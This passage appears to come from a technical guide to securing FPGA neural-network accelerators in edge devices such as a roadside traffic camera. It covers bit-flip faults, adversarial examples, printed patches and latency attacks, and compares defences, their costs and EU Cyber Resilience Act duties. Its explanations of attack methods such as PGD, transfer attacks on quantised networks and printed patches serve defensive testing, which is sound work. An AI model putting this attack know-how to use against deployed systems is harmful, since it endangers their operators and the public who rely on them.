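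A vote hides a broken copy but doesn't repair it, so triplication works best together with scrubbing. Triplication also depends on the copies failing independently, but a circuit like DeepStrike's lowers the voltage for all three at once. Three full copies wouldn't fit on the camera's chip. The camera could instead run each picture three times on the same circuit, which would keep the accelerator busy about 4.5% of the time. A vote among the three results would correct for a brief disturbance but not for a flipped weight, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

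Checksums can detect changed weights, but an attacker can easily change weights without changing a simple sum. For example, the weights 5, −3 and 1 add up to 3. Flipping the top bit of the first two gives −123, 125 and 1, which also add up to 3. A message authentication code would detect this change. Reading a DPU's 5.3 million bytes of weights once a minute takes only about 88,000 bytes per second of memory traffic, but leaves up to a minute in which the device may act on wrong answers. Tags that the chip checks on every read remove that delay.

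**Range limits** replace any activation outside its normal range with the nearest allowed value. They would stop the −750 in the earlier example from spreading through the network. They did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six image networks tested. Abumandour and colleagues attribute this to 8-bit arithmetic, which already keeps values within almost the same limits. Activations in a binarised network can only be +1 or −1, so range limits would have no effect on them.

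The same researchers tested DeepDyve, which uses a second network to check the first one's answers. It flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't recover the right answers. A warning might be enough for a camera that can raise an alarm and reload its model.

### Watching the voltage for signs of a fault

Faults change which wires switch, so they change the chip's power use. Meyers checked whether an accelerator was working properly using the same kind of sensors that attackers can use to spy on it. The detector divides each sensor recording into short windows, compares each window's total with a learned limit, and adds up the results over several pictures.

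He tested it on three binarised FINN networks, with random flips in up to 10% of the weights. These are the times needed to detect at least 99% of faults at 30 pictures per second:

| Network | 1% of weights flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.43 s | 0.57 s | 0.10 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.00 s | 0.33 s | 0.23 s |
| Traffic signs | Not detected in a reasonable time | 0.37 s | 0.17 s |

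The detector was trained only on flipped weights, but it also recognised neurons stuck at 0 or 1. In the convolutional digit network, it needed three to five images to recognise these stuck neurons. The detector used about 60 LUTs, or 0.1% of a PYNQ-Z2. The four sensors used another 3.9%, though Meyers says one sensor would be enough in a product.

These results are promising for detecting widespread damage, such as that from a failing power supply, but they provide little evidence about detecting an attack. One per cent of the camera's weights is about 15,000 bits, while a bit-flip attack may need only a couple of dozen. Meyers used random faults and didn't test an attacker trying to avoid detection. For the traffic-sign network, the undetected 1% reduced accuracy by less than half a point, but a few chosen flips could be just as hard to detect and do far more damage.

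A voltage sensor might be more useful for detecting the dip, since a strike has to lower the voltage enough to slow the logic. The owner would have to keep the sensor's readings away from other software, which could otherwise use them to spy on the pictures.

### Newer defences against bit-flip attacks

*ObfusBFA* (2025) adds random dummy operations to the network so that an attacker's carefully chosen bit flips do no more harm than random ones. This makes sense against attacks that depend on flipping particular bits, but it may be less effective against CoarseHammer, which targets bits less precisely.

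Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, propose detecting attacks with performance counters that passively record how a network runs on the accelerator and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. They recommend these counters for small devices because the overhead is low. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses built-in performance monitors to detect bit-flip attacks.

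Counters of this kind should suit a device that does the same work for every picture, but a flipped weight in the camera's network changes the answer without changing the number of steps, the memory traffic or the running time. To detect this, a counter would have to record something about the values themselves, such as how often each neuron outputs a 1. A buyer should ask what the counters measure, and whether anyone has tested them against flips chosen to keep those measurements normal.

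## Testing against inputs made to mislead or slow the model

An attacker can make the camera give a wrong answer by changing the scene in front of it, without flipping a bit or touching the device. The weights and the circuit stay correct, so checks for tampering don't detect the attack. On some devices, an altered input can also make each inference take longer or use more energy.

### How a small change misleads a network

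An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it doesn't depend on earlier tampering with the model or chip. In Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study of radar-image networks on FPGAs, the attacker looks for the altered input *x*′ that

maximises *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*), with no value in *x*′ more than *ε* away from the original

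Here *f* is the network, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A common choice for *ε* is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker's software calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. It repeats these steps, often 20 times.

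For a single neuron, the attacker can work out the most harmful change directly. Each input moves by *ε* against the sign of its weight, and the output falls by *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes. The neuron worked by hand earlier has weights 0.62, −0.34 and 0.11, so its output falls by 1.07 × *ε*. Suppose the device reports a vehicle when the output is at least 0.45. The last two columns use the 4-bit version, with a step of 1/8:

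| Change to each input | Exact output | Rounded inputs | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 6, 2, 4 | 0.484 |
| 0.04 | 0.490 | 6, 2, 4 | 0.484 |
| 0.08 | 0.447 | 6, 2, 3 | 0.469 |
| 0.12 | 0.405 | 5, 3, 3 | 0.344 |

Rounding removes the change of 0.04. At 0.08, the exact neuron misses the vehicle, but the rounded one still reports it. Increasing the change from 0.08 to 0.12 lowers the exact output by 0.043. The rounded output falls by 0.125 because two inputs cross a rounding boundary. A deep network rounds again after every layer, so rounding can remove or amplify a change at each layer.

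A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Changing each by 0.01 can shift a weighted sum of them by about 31 times the average size of a weight, which is why changes too small to see can be enough to mislead the model.

### Whether quantisation protects the network

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, attacked floating-point, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of small networks for microcontrollers. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked an 8-bit network without access to its weights. They ran 50,000 images through the network, trained a copy on its outputs, used projected gradient descent (PGD) on the copy to make adversarial images, and tested those images on the original. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that use brain signals to identify which of four movements a person is imagining.

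The table gives accuracy before and after each attack:

| Network | Attack | Floating point | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Costa and Pinto | Square, run on each version | 88.3% → 6.1% | 87.5% → 82.3% |
| Same | Square, made on the floating-point version | 88.3% → 6.1% | 87.5% → 29.9% |
| Same | DeepFool, made on the floating-point version | 88.3% → 6.6% | 87.5% → 78.4% |
| Same | AutoAttack, made on the floating-point version | 88.3% → 7.1% | 87.5% → 9.8% |
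| CIFAR-10, Huckelberry and colleagues | PGD at 8/255, made on a copy | 84.8% → 40.2% | 85.3% → 38.0% |
| Brain signals, Rehman and Shafique | PGD, run on each version | 57.4% → 22.8% | 57.4% → 22.6% |

The Square attack adds random squares to a picture and keeps those that increase the error. Pictures it made on the floating-point version of the network cut the 8-bit version's accuracy to 29.9%. The same attack had little effect when run directly on the 8-bit version, so that test alone would have missed the vulnerability.

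DeepFool looks for the smallest input change that makes the model misclassify, and rounding often removes that change. AutoAttack's changes were about twice as large overall, and nearly all of the damage they caused remained after rounding. In the brain-signal test, the accuracy of both versions fell slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Huckelberry and colleagues argue that their attack exploits something specific to quantised hardware. Their figures don't support this well, because the attack did nearly as much damage to the floating-point network. A simpler explanation is that rounding hampers some older attacks but makes little difference to theirs. They also had the network's real training pictures and bypassed the sensor when feeding in images. They estimate that collecting the 50,000 answers would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller.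 The roadside camera would take about 28 minutes at 30 pictures per second. On a network that only decides whether a person is present, PGD lowered accuracy much less, from 86.1% to 75.7%.

Using fewer than 8 bits gives limited protection. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that networks with lower bit widths did slightly better than floating-point ones against moderate PGD attacks, but every version collapsed once the bound reached 0.03, just below 8/255. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks resisted the smallest changes, then lost accuracy more steeply as the attack grew. Low precision did little against patches, visible patterns that cover part of the picture. Patches made on a 32-bit model still worked at 8, 4 and 2 bits. This weakness matters more for a camera on a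 pole, because an attacker can print a patch and hold it in front of the lens.

None of these experiments used a binarised network like the camera's. The camera's network has weights of only +1 or −1, so every pixel counts equally. In the first layer, a 3×3 window over three colours has 27 weights, so changing each colour value by 8 levels can move the sum by 216. Whether that crosses a threshold depends on the picture. The operator has no published result to rely on and should assume the camera is vulnerable until a test shows otherwise.

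### Hidden gradients

Rounding hides the gradient that PGD needs. The first input of the 4-bit neuron is 0.8, or 6.4 steps, which rounds to 6. Changing it to 0.79 or 0.81 still gives 6, so the output stays the same and the estimated gradient is zero. A zero gradient gives PGD no direction in which to change the input. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The ZOO attack estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. Running it directly on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network didn't lower accuracy at all, but images it had generated using the floating-point version lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy to 39.6%. Costa and Pinto found that 70% of estimated gradient values were zero in the floating-point network and 88% in the 8-bit one. A binarised activation is flat everywhere except at its threshold, so a test that only runs this kind of attack directly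 on the camera could make it seem much more robust than it is.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally when calculating the network's output but leaves the rounding out when calculating the gradient. Developers train many quantised networks this way, so the owner may already have the code.

### Testing the model that ships

The quantised network that ships can have almost the same accuracy on ordinary inputs as its floating-point original but behave very differently under attack. The engineer should therefore test attacks on the quantised version and use the original only as an additional source of attacks.

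1. Run PGD with straight-through gradients on a software copy that matches the device's arithmetic exactly.
2. Use more steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling. Then raise the bound. If accuracy stays high even when the changes are large enough to ruin the picture, the gradients are probably still hidden.
3. Make adversarial examples on the floating-point original, and on a copy trained from the device's answers, and try them on the quantised network.
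4. Run an attack that uses only the device's answers and no gradients.
5. Replay the successful pictures on the real board, through the same resizing and colour conversion that camera images go through.

Only the most successful attack on each picture counts. If an attack transferred from another model does better than one made directly against the model being tested, the direct test was too weak.

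Rehman and Shafique measure transfer with

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under the direct attack)

For the researchers' main 8-bit network, this ratio is (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 0.994, so attacks made on the floating-point version worked almost as well as attacks made directly on the 8-bit one. When the researchers instead removed half of the weights, the ratio was 0.963 for attacks made on the original network and used on the reduced one, and 0.928 for the reverse.

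How well attacks transfer seems to depend on the network. Rehman and Shafique found that the gradients of their floating-point and 8-bit versions pointed in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.998 out of 1). Costa and Pinto found a similarity of 0 for two of their three networks. The studies used different networks and quantisation methods, and it isn't clear which difference matters, so an owner has to measure transfer on the actual design.

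When Rehman and Shafique ran their 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, 95% to 98% of the predictions matched the simulation. This is good evidence that simulation is useful, though some operations on the board still ran in floating point.

Robustness results should also include the model's accuracy without an attack. With 70% of its weights removed, one brain-signal network's accuracy fell only from 26.0% to 24.0% under attack, but it had little accuracy left to lose.

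### Inputs that waste time or energy

Other attacks increase the model's computation without changing its answer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) groups them by the step where the computation increases. Three of these groups matter for small devices.

Some accelerators save energy by skipping activations that are zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) cites one that halved energy use on average this way. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that a sponge example is an input that cancels this saving by producing as few zeros as possible. The effect may be small for ordinary image classifiers. Gu and colleagues report that a later study measured an energy increase of at most about 3% and couldn't reproduce the original results.

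Spiking networks are more exposed because their energy use depends directly on how many pulses they send. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an attack that multiplied the number of pulse-driven operations by 1.5 to 2.6 while leaving at least 98% of predictions unchanged. If those operations used all of a sensor's energy, a battery meant to last a year could run out in under five months. The energy figures are estimates for one chip and leave out static power, so the real loss would be smaller.

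A network with early exits stops computing once its confidence in a prediction is high enough, so an attacker can slow it down with inputs that keep confidence low. In a test of the DeepSloth attack, the device handled easy pictures and sent hard ones to a server. The attack made the device send 96% of CIFAR-10 pictures to the server and raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. It also severely reduced accuracy, which an owner might notice sooner than the delay.

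An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. Comparing every pair of *n* boxes takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 5,000 for 101 boxes and 180 million for 19,000. The Groundswell attack raised the number of boxes from 101 to 19,000 by making the detector detect objects that weren't there. The total delay rose much less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor, but that is still too slow for 30 frames per second.

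*Overload* (2023) attacks the same step on edge devices, and Gu and colleagues give its largest reported slowdown as tenfold. They also describe a re-test by Monteuuis and colleagues that casts doubt on such figures. Four published attacks failed to transfer between versions or sizes of the same detector family, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. Monteuuis and colleagues also calculated that the attacks couldn't cause delays of 100 to 500 milliseconds when a graphics processor did the filtering. With a general-purpose processor, the delay could reach 2 seconds for an older detector but stayed under 500 milliseconds for a newer one. An FPGA system-on-chip that filters on its small processor cores is closer to the general-purpose case, and a device that must finish each frame in 33 milliseconds can tolerate far less delay than 100 milliseconds.

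### Designs with fixed timing

Most of these attacks would not work on the roadside camera because it has no early exit and no boxes to filter. An input can still change how many wires switch, and therefore how much power the chip draws. But the accelerator is idle most of the time, so even an image that doubled the chip's 2.1 W during inference would add only about 0.03 W on average.

An attack can slow a device even when its neural network runs in nearly fixed time. The TrackFlood attack targeted object detectors that need no box filtering, running on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detector's own running time changed by no more than 1%, but false objects overloaded the software that tracks objects between frames. With image changes bounded at 8/255, total delay rose by at most 1.47 times and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255, where the changes are easier to see, delay rose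 by up to 13.5 times and every frame missed the deadline.

Designers can make a design whose running time varies with the input run in constant time by always doing the maximum work, but Isakov and colleagues point out that this cancels the savings from skipping work. A device that keeps zero-skipping or early exits needs a battery and cooling sized for inputs that allow neither.

### Defences a small device can afford

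| Defence | Cost on the device | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None if the network stays the same size | Lower ordinary accuracy; attacks can still transfer |
| Comparing answers for the original and a simplified picture | A second inference | Larger changes |
| Limit on boxes before filtering | Little | False boxes can push out real ones |
| Time limit per frame | A timer | An attacker can trigger the fallback repeatedly |

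Adversarial training creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Nearly all the extra work happens before deployment. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used it for an 8-bit AlexNet on a ZCU104 board. The network classified 92.0% of ordinary radar pictures correctly and 74.7% under PGD at 8/255. It took 2.55 milliseconds per picture, according to the design tools. Removing less useful channels cut the time to 0.49 milliseconds and lowered accuracy under attack to 71.6%. The design used 882 multiplier blocks, about four times as many as the camera's chip has.

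Adversarial training can severely reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In tests by Costa and Pinto, training with PGD lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.8%, and a person detector's from 91.0% to 78.5%. None of the four training methods they tested stopped attacks from transferring between precisions.

The input check in the table, feature squeezing, reduces the number of colours, smooths the picture and raises an alarm if the network's answer changes a lot. The camera has plenty of time for the second inference. Costa and Pinto found that simplifying the input worked well against small changes and poorly against larger ones. But they used only adversarial examples made for the undefended network, so their results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows about the check.

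Blocking anyone who submits many similar inputs can stop some attacks on online services. It works poorly for a fixed camera, because its ordinary frames are nearly identical.

A limit on the number of boxes has to apply before filtering, which is the slow step. One common detector package lets the owner limit how many objects it reports, and lowering that limit from 300 to 10 made attacks look harmless in the re-test. But Gu and colleagues point out that the package applies the limit after filtering, so it doesn't shorten that step. Suppose filtering 1,000 boxes takes 1 millisecond on the device and each frame has 9 milliseconds to spare. If filtering time grows with the square of the number of boxes, the limit should be 3,000. *Overload* warns that such a limit has to be reset for each type of hardware.

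The object tracker needs its own limit on how many objects it stores, because one that accepts 100 detections per frame and keeps each for 30 frames can build up 3,000 false objects. Training can also help defend against latency attacks, and *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) presents what it describes as the first specialised defence against them for detectors on edge devices.

A time limit works regardless of what caused the delay, provided that the fallback is safe. Repeating the last answer after a timeout could hide a vehicle that has just arrived, so the camera should report that it has no result. To test these limits, the engineer should measure the share of late frames with ordinary inputs and with hostile ones, then report the difference. A well-designed device normally has no late frames with ordinary inputs, so calculating a ratio would mean dividing by zero.

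## Choosing defences that fit the power, latency and area available

Time limits, leakage defences and fault checks all compete for the same small chip, and an engineer can't fit them all. This procedure keeps a minor risk from using up the room that a bigger one needs:

1. Fix the limits: spare logic and memory, time per input, power, lowest acceptable accuracy and price per unit.
2. Rank the threats by likelihood multiplied by harm.
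3. Remove the exposures that cost nothing at run time, such as an open debug port.
4. Rank the threats again and spend what remains on the largest risk left, one defence at a time.
5. Rebuild the design and repeat the timing, accuracy, leakage and fault tests. Return to step 4 until the next defence costs more than the risk it removes.

### The camera's budget

The usage figures below come from Ahmed and colleagues, and the chip's totals from El-Hadedy:

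| Resource | On the chip | One network | Left over | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUTs | 53,200 | 47.87% | 27,700 | 96% | 144% |
| Flip-flops | 106,400 | 29.70% | 74,800 | 59% | 89% |
| BRAMs | 140 | 71.07% | 40.5 | 142% | 213% |
| Multiplier blocks | 220 | 0% | 220 | 0% | 0% |

A second copy would exceed the available BRAM, and a third would also exceed the available LUTs. Planning to use every spare LUT is unwise too, because a nearly full chip is hard for design tools to wire up. Limiting total use to 80% leaves about 17,000 LUTs available.

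The camera has far more spare time than spare area. A frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and the accelerator can accept a new one every 0.5 milliseconds. Each frame takes longer than that to cross the whole pipeline, but roughly 4.5 milliseconds at most, based on nine layers at 0.5 milliseconds each. Sending the same frame through three times would take about 5.5 milliseconds and add at most 0.06 W.

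The designer could also use spare speed to save area. The camera needs only 30 pictures per second, so each layer could be folded much further, which would use fewer LUTs and might free BRAM as well. The weights would fit in 42 BRAMs if packed perfectly, but the design uses 99.5, partly for buffers and probably partly because layers that read many weights at once need many memories side by side. A second copy might then fit, but the designer would have to rebuild the design to find out.

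Power is the least certain limit, because the camera's 2.1 W figure appears to be a design-tool estimate and covers only the chip. The operator should size the power supply based on the measured power draw of the finished camera.

### Ranking the threats

The figures below are invented to show the method. The last column is for an operator who has taken every step that adds no run-time overhead.

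| Threat to the fleet | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | After the free steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the model from flash | 10% | €200,000 | €20,000 | €4,000 |
| Malware arrives through updates | 2% | €800,000 | €16,000 | €8,000 |
| Printed pattern misleads a camera | 30% | €10,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Lasting fault causes wrong answers | 50% | €2,000 | €1,000 | €50 |
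| Thief recovers weights from power use | 0.1% | €200,000 | €200 | €200 |

The defences that use almost no area or power are encrypting and signing the bitstream, closing the debug port, refusing old updates, fixing the accelerator's memory addresses, removing unused software and restarting every night. They do take engineering time. These may be nearly all the defences a microcontroller can support, though the survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise also found memory read-out locks and adversarial training practical.

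Malware is now the largest risk. The best response is to put control of the FPGA fabric's reset, clock and configuration in TrustZone's secure world, and to test each update on ten cameras before sending it to the rest. Neither measure uses much fabric. With the addresses fixed, El-Hadedy's job gate would add little protection.

The operator should also check which guesses affect the ranking of threats. Power analysis would still rank below the printed pattern if it were ten times as likely as estimated. But if the loss from a printed pattern were ten times the estimate, that threat would rank first, so it deserves research before anyone designs a circuit.

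### What fits in the remaining fabric

Full duplication doesn't fit in the camera's current design, but several smaller protections against wrong answers do. The sizes here are estimates based on the network's dimensions.

The last layer has 512 × 10 = 5,120 one-bit weights, about 0.3% of the total. At 64 bits per LUT, storing each extra copy of these weights takes 80 LUTs. A circuit that did one multiplication per cycle would finish in 5,120 of the roughly 50,000 cycles available, so three copies of the whole layer could be very small.

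A majority vote among three copies of the layer would correct a fault in one copy, but not the Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues put in this layer, because a tampered compiler would put it in all three. Software on the processor cores could instead recompute the layer from its 512 input bits. That check is independent of the compiler and needs only 64 extra bytes per picture, but it would miss a Trojan in an earlier layer.

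The thresholds are also worth using extra area to protect, since one flipped bit can leave a neuron stuck at one output. The network has about 1,900 thresholds, totalling about 20,000 bits, so two extra copies would take about 620 LUTs plus the voting logic.

Checking the weights between frames requires a circuit that reads all 193 kilobytes and verifies a tag. A circuit like El-Hadedy's gate, including its cipher, can process 96 bytes in 3.6 microseconds. At that rate, one pass over the weights would take about 7 milliseconds, which fits in the idle time if the weight memories have a free port. Scrubbing the configuration needs a few hundred more LUTs.

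These defences all fit the power, latency and area available, but the operator doesn't need to build them. The nightly restart already removes most of the harm from lasting faults, and on the figures above, preventing the rest would save €50 a year. The software check of the last layer is the easiest to justify, because it also addresses a supply-chain attack.

### The cost of each defence

M marks a figure measured on a board, T a design tool's count, S a simulation result and E an estimate for the camera. A dash means there is no comparable figure. Accuracy changes come from test sets.

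| Defence | Threat covered | Area | Delay | Energy or power | Accuracy loss | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, signed bitstream | Copied or replaced flash | None in the fabric | Start-up only | None while running | None | A newer chip if the old one is flawed |
| Fixed addresses | Redirected accelerator | Almost none (E) | None | None | None | No |
| WADJET gate | Unapproved or repeated jobs | 3,965 LUTs (T) | 10 µs per job (M) | — | None | A second board |
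| SeDA memory protection | Memory probes and tampering | Encryption engine | Close to zero (S) | Under 1.6% of memory energy (S) | None | Only for a fixed chip |
| MaskedNet masking | Power and EM analysis | 2.7 × LUTs, 1.4 × BRAMs (T) | 2.3 × cycles (T) | — | None expected | A larger FPGA |
| Two interchangeable versions of the weights | Weight theft through EM signals | 2.1 × model size | 2.2 → 5.7 ms (M) | — | 0.5 points | No |
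| Three full copies | Fault in one copy | 144% of LUTs, 213% of BRAMs (E) | Little | Up to 3 × (E) | None | A larger FPGA |
| Same picture three times | Brief faults | Almost none (E) | 1 ms (E) | At most 0.06 W (E) | None | No |
| Scrubbing | Flipped configuration bits | 319 LUTs, 4 BRAMs (T) | None | — | None | No |
| Weight tags | Changed weights | About 4,000 LUTs (E) | 7 ms of idle time (E) | — | None | No |
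| Four voltage sensors | Widespread faults | 4% of LUTs (T) | None | — | None | No |
| Adversarial training | Misleading inputs | None | None | None | 5.7 points | No |

Few of these designs have a published energy figure, so an engineer with a battery-powered device will have to measure.

An engineer also can't estimate the total overhead of combined defences by adding up their individual overheads. Some overheads multiply, so if masking takes 2.7 times the logic and triplication takes three copies, using both takes about 8.1 times the original logic. Others overlap, because one cipher circuit could check both jobs and weights at different times.

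Percentages may also be calculated from different totals. The WADJET gate uses 7.5% of the chip's LUTs, which equals 16% of the LUTs used by the camera's network and 75% of those used by the accelerator it was built to guard.

A defence that fits in the available LUTs may still need too many BRAMs. BYOTee, which runs sensitive code on small processors built in Zynq-7000 fabric, needs 2,232 to 6,778 LUTs for each isolated area. The camera has enough LUTs for even the largest area beside its network. But each area also needs 16 to 45.5 BRAMs, and the camera has 40.5, so the largest would not fit.

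The same system's overhead can vary widely depending on what it protects. In El-Hadedy's comparison, ShEF adds almost no running time when it protects only registers, but multiplies running time by up to 3.83 when it protects memory. Published overheads can help rule out a defence, but confirming that one fits requires building it on the actual chip.

### Defences that conflict

Redundancy can make power analysis easier. Suppose 100 circuits switch independently and an attacker wants the value in one of them. The correlation is at most 1/√100 = 0.1, so by the rule of thumb the attack needs 2,800 traces. If the designer triplicates only that circuit, its three copies switch together and their signals add up. The correlation becomes

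3 / √(3² + 99) = 0.29

and the attack needs about 340 traces. Repeating the calculation over time has a milder effect. Three runs of each picture give the attacker three readings, so the attack needs about a third as many pictures.

Lowering the supply voltage saves power but reduces the margin against faults. On the ZCU102 boards that Salami and colleagues tested, an attacker would have to lower the voltage by about 280 millivolts from its normal level to cause errors, but on a board already running at its lowest safe voltage, a very small further drop would be enough. A device that an attacker can reach should keep its normal voltage and save power by idling.

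Remote updates pose the hardest conflict to settle. Without them, a crew would have to visit 500 poles to fix a flaw, and many cameras would go unfixed. But anyone who steals the signing key can use remote updates to reach the whole fleet in an afternoon. They are still the better choice for a networked camera if the signing key stays offline and a few cameras receive each release first.

### A camera in an attacker's hands

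If a company sells the same camera to the public, anyone can buy one and spend months attacking it, so model theft becomes the main concern. The first purchase should be a newer chip with stronger bitstream protection than the Zynq-7020's.

Defending against power analysis then becomes worthwhile. If masking enlarged the camera's network as much as it enlarged MaskedNet, the network would need about 68,800 LUTs (129% of those on the old chip) and 139 of the chip's 140 BRAMs. It would still process about 870 pictures per second. Folding could reduce the area by giving up some of that speed, but it would also make the weights easier to measure, so a larger chip is the safer choice.

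Masking can't prevent an attacker from training an imitation of the model on the camera's outputs, so it is worth the extra power, latency and area only if the exact weights are much more valuable than such an imitation.

### A camera exposed to radiation

A camera on an aircraft faces little risk of theft, but at cruising altitude it is exposed to a few hundred times as many neutrons as at sea level. If the factor is 300, the camera could expect a bit flip in its bitstream about once a month and one in its weights about every two years.

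Scrubbing, weight tags and extra copies of the thresholds, which were barely worth building for the roadside camera, now take priority. Together they would use very roughly 5,000 LUTs and 4 BRAMs, and the camera also has time to run inference on each picture three times. The engineer then has to repeat the fault-injection campaign, because the protective circuits can fail too.

Masking would be a poor choice for this aircraft because it would more than double the logic, giving neutrons more configuration bits to hit. Signed updates should stay, since an attacker doesn't need physical access to the aircraft to send it a malicious update.

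### Newer chips and embedded FPGA fabric

Newer low-power FPGAs mainly improve bitstream protection. AMD's Spartan UltraScale+ family, announced in 2024, can derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips and supports signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Microchip's PolarFire chips keep their configuration in on-chip flash cells, so a thief has no separate flash chip to copy. None of these features hides an accelerator's power use while it computes.

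Das, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, propose adding a small block of FPGA fabric to fixed chips that run language models. The fixed circuits would do the heavy arithmetic, and the fabric would handle security and accept new defences after sale. They rate five uses for it:

| Use of the fabric | Hardware cost | Speed cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide critical logic from the factory | Medium | Medium | Mature |
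| Tie the configuration to one chip | Low | Low | Mature |
| Mask, balance or blur power use | Medium | Medium | Emerging |
| Run sensitive calculations in isolation | High | High | Research |
| Monitor for attacks and patch flaws | Medium | Medium | Research |

The appeal is that owners of a fixed chip normally can't repair its circuits. But the ratings are judgements, not based on measurements of area, power or delay. All five uses also get the top rating for security, so the ratings don't help a designer choose among them.

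The proposal also assumes the fabric can be trusted even when the chip around it may not be, although the same factory could make both. Some of its suggested noise generators are ring oscillators, which attackers also use to sense or disturb voltage. An owner would need strict control over who can configure the fabric, and Das and colleagues call for a secure update process and formal limits on what the fabric may do.

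### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. Its duties start in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
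| 11 December 2027 | All other duties |

The reporting duties already apply, including to products sold before the Act. The other duties apply to a product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date.

From then on, a camera's manufacturer must document a security risk assessment and keep it up to date. The threat model and test results from this procedure would supply most of that assessment. The manufacturer must also exercise due diligence on bought-in and open-source components, list the product's software components, and protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, programs and configuration according to the risk. It must handle vulnerabilities for as long as buyers are expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. A camera meant to last ten years therefore probably needs about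 ten years of support.

Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, if the risk assessment finds that this requirement applies. A new camera built around a Zynq-7020 in 2028 could have trouble meeting it, because the chip is probably vulnerable to Starbleed, which is publicly known and has no patch. The manufacturer would have to show that its design deals with the risk or explain why the requirement doesn't apply. It is unclear how regulators will treat such chips.

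The Act lists FPGAs "with security-related functionalities" and smart-home security cameras as important products, which face stricter assessment. The implementing rules, as reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, classify a product by its core functionality, so containing such an FPGA doesn't by itself put a camera on the list. A roadside traffic camera isn't a smart-home product, so it may well fall outside the list. A public road authority that builds cameras only for its own use may be outside the Act altogether.

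If EU law classes the product as a high-risk AI system, a manufacturer that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and shows this in the product's declaration of conformity, also satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. The manufacturer must still meet that article's accuracy and robustness requirements, so a product with signed firmware could still fall short if a printed pattern can fool its network.

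The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), manufacturers currently have to type these reports into a web form because the platform can't yet take them automatically.

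A published attack doesn't by itself require a report. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that there must be reliable evidence of malicious use, and gives a compromised channel for security updates as an example of a severe incident. The manufacturer therefore needs someone who can assess a suspicious camera quickly, even at weekends. Breaching the main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.
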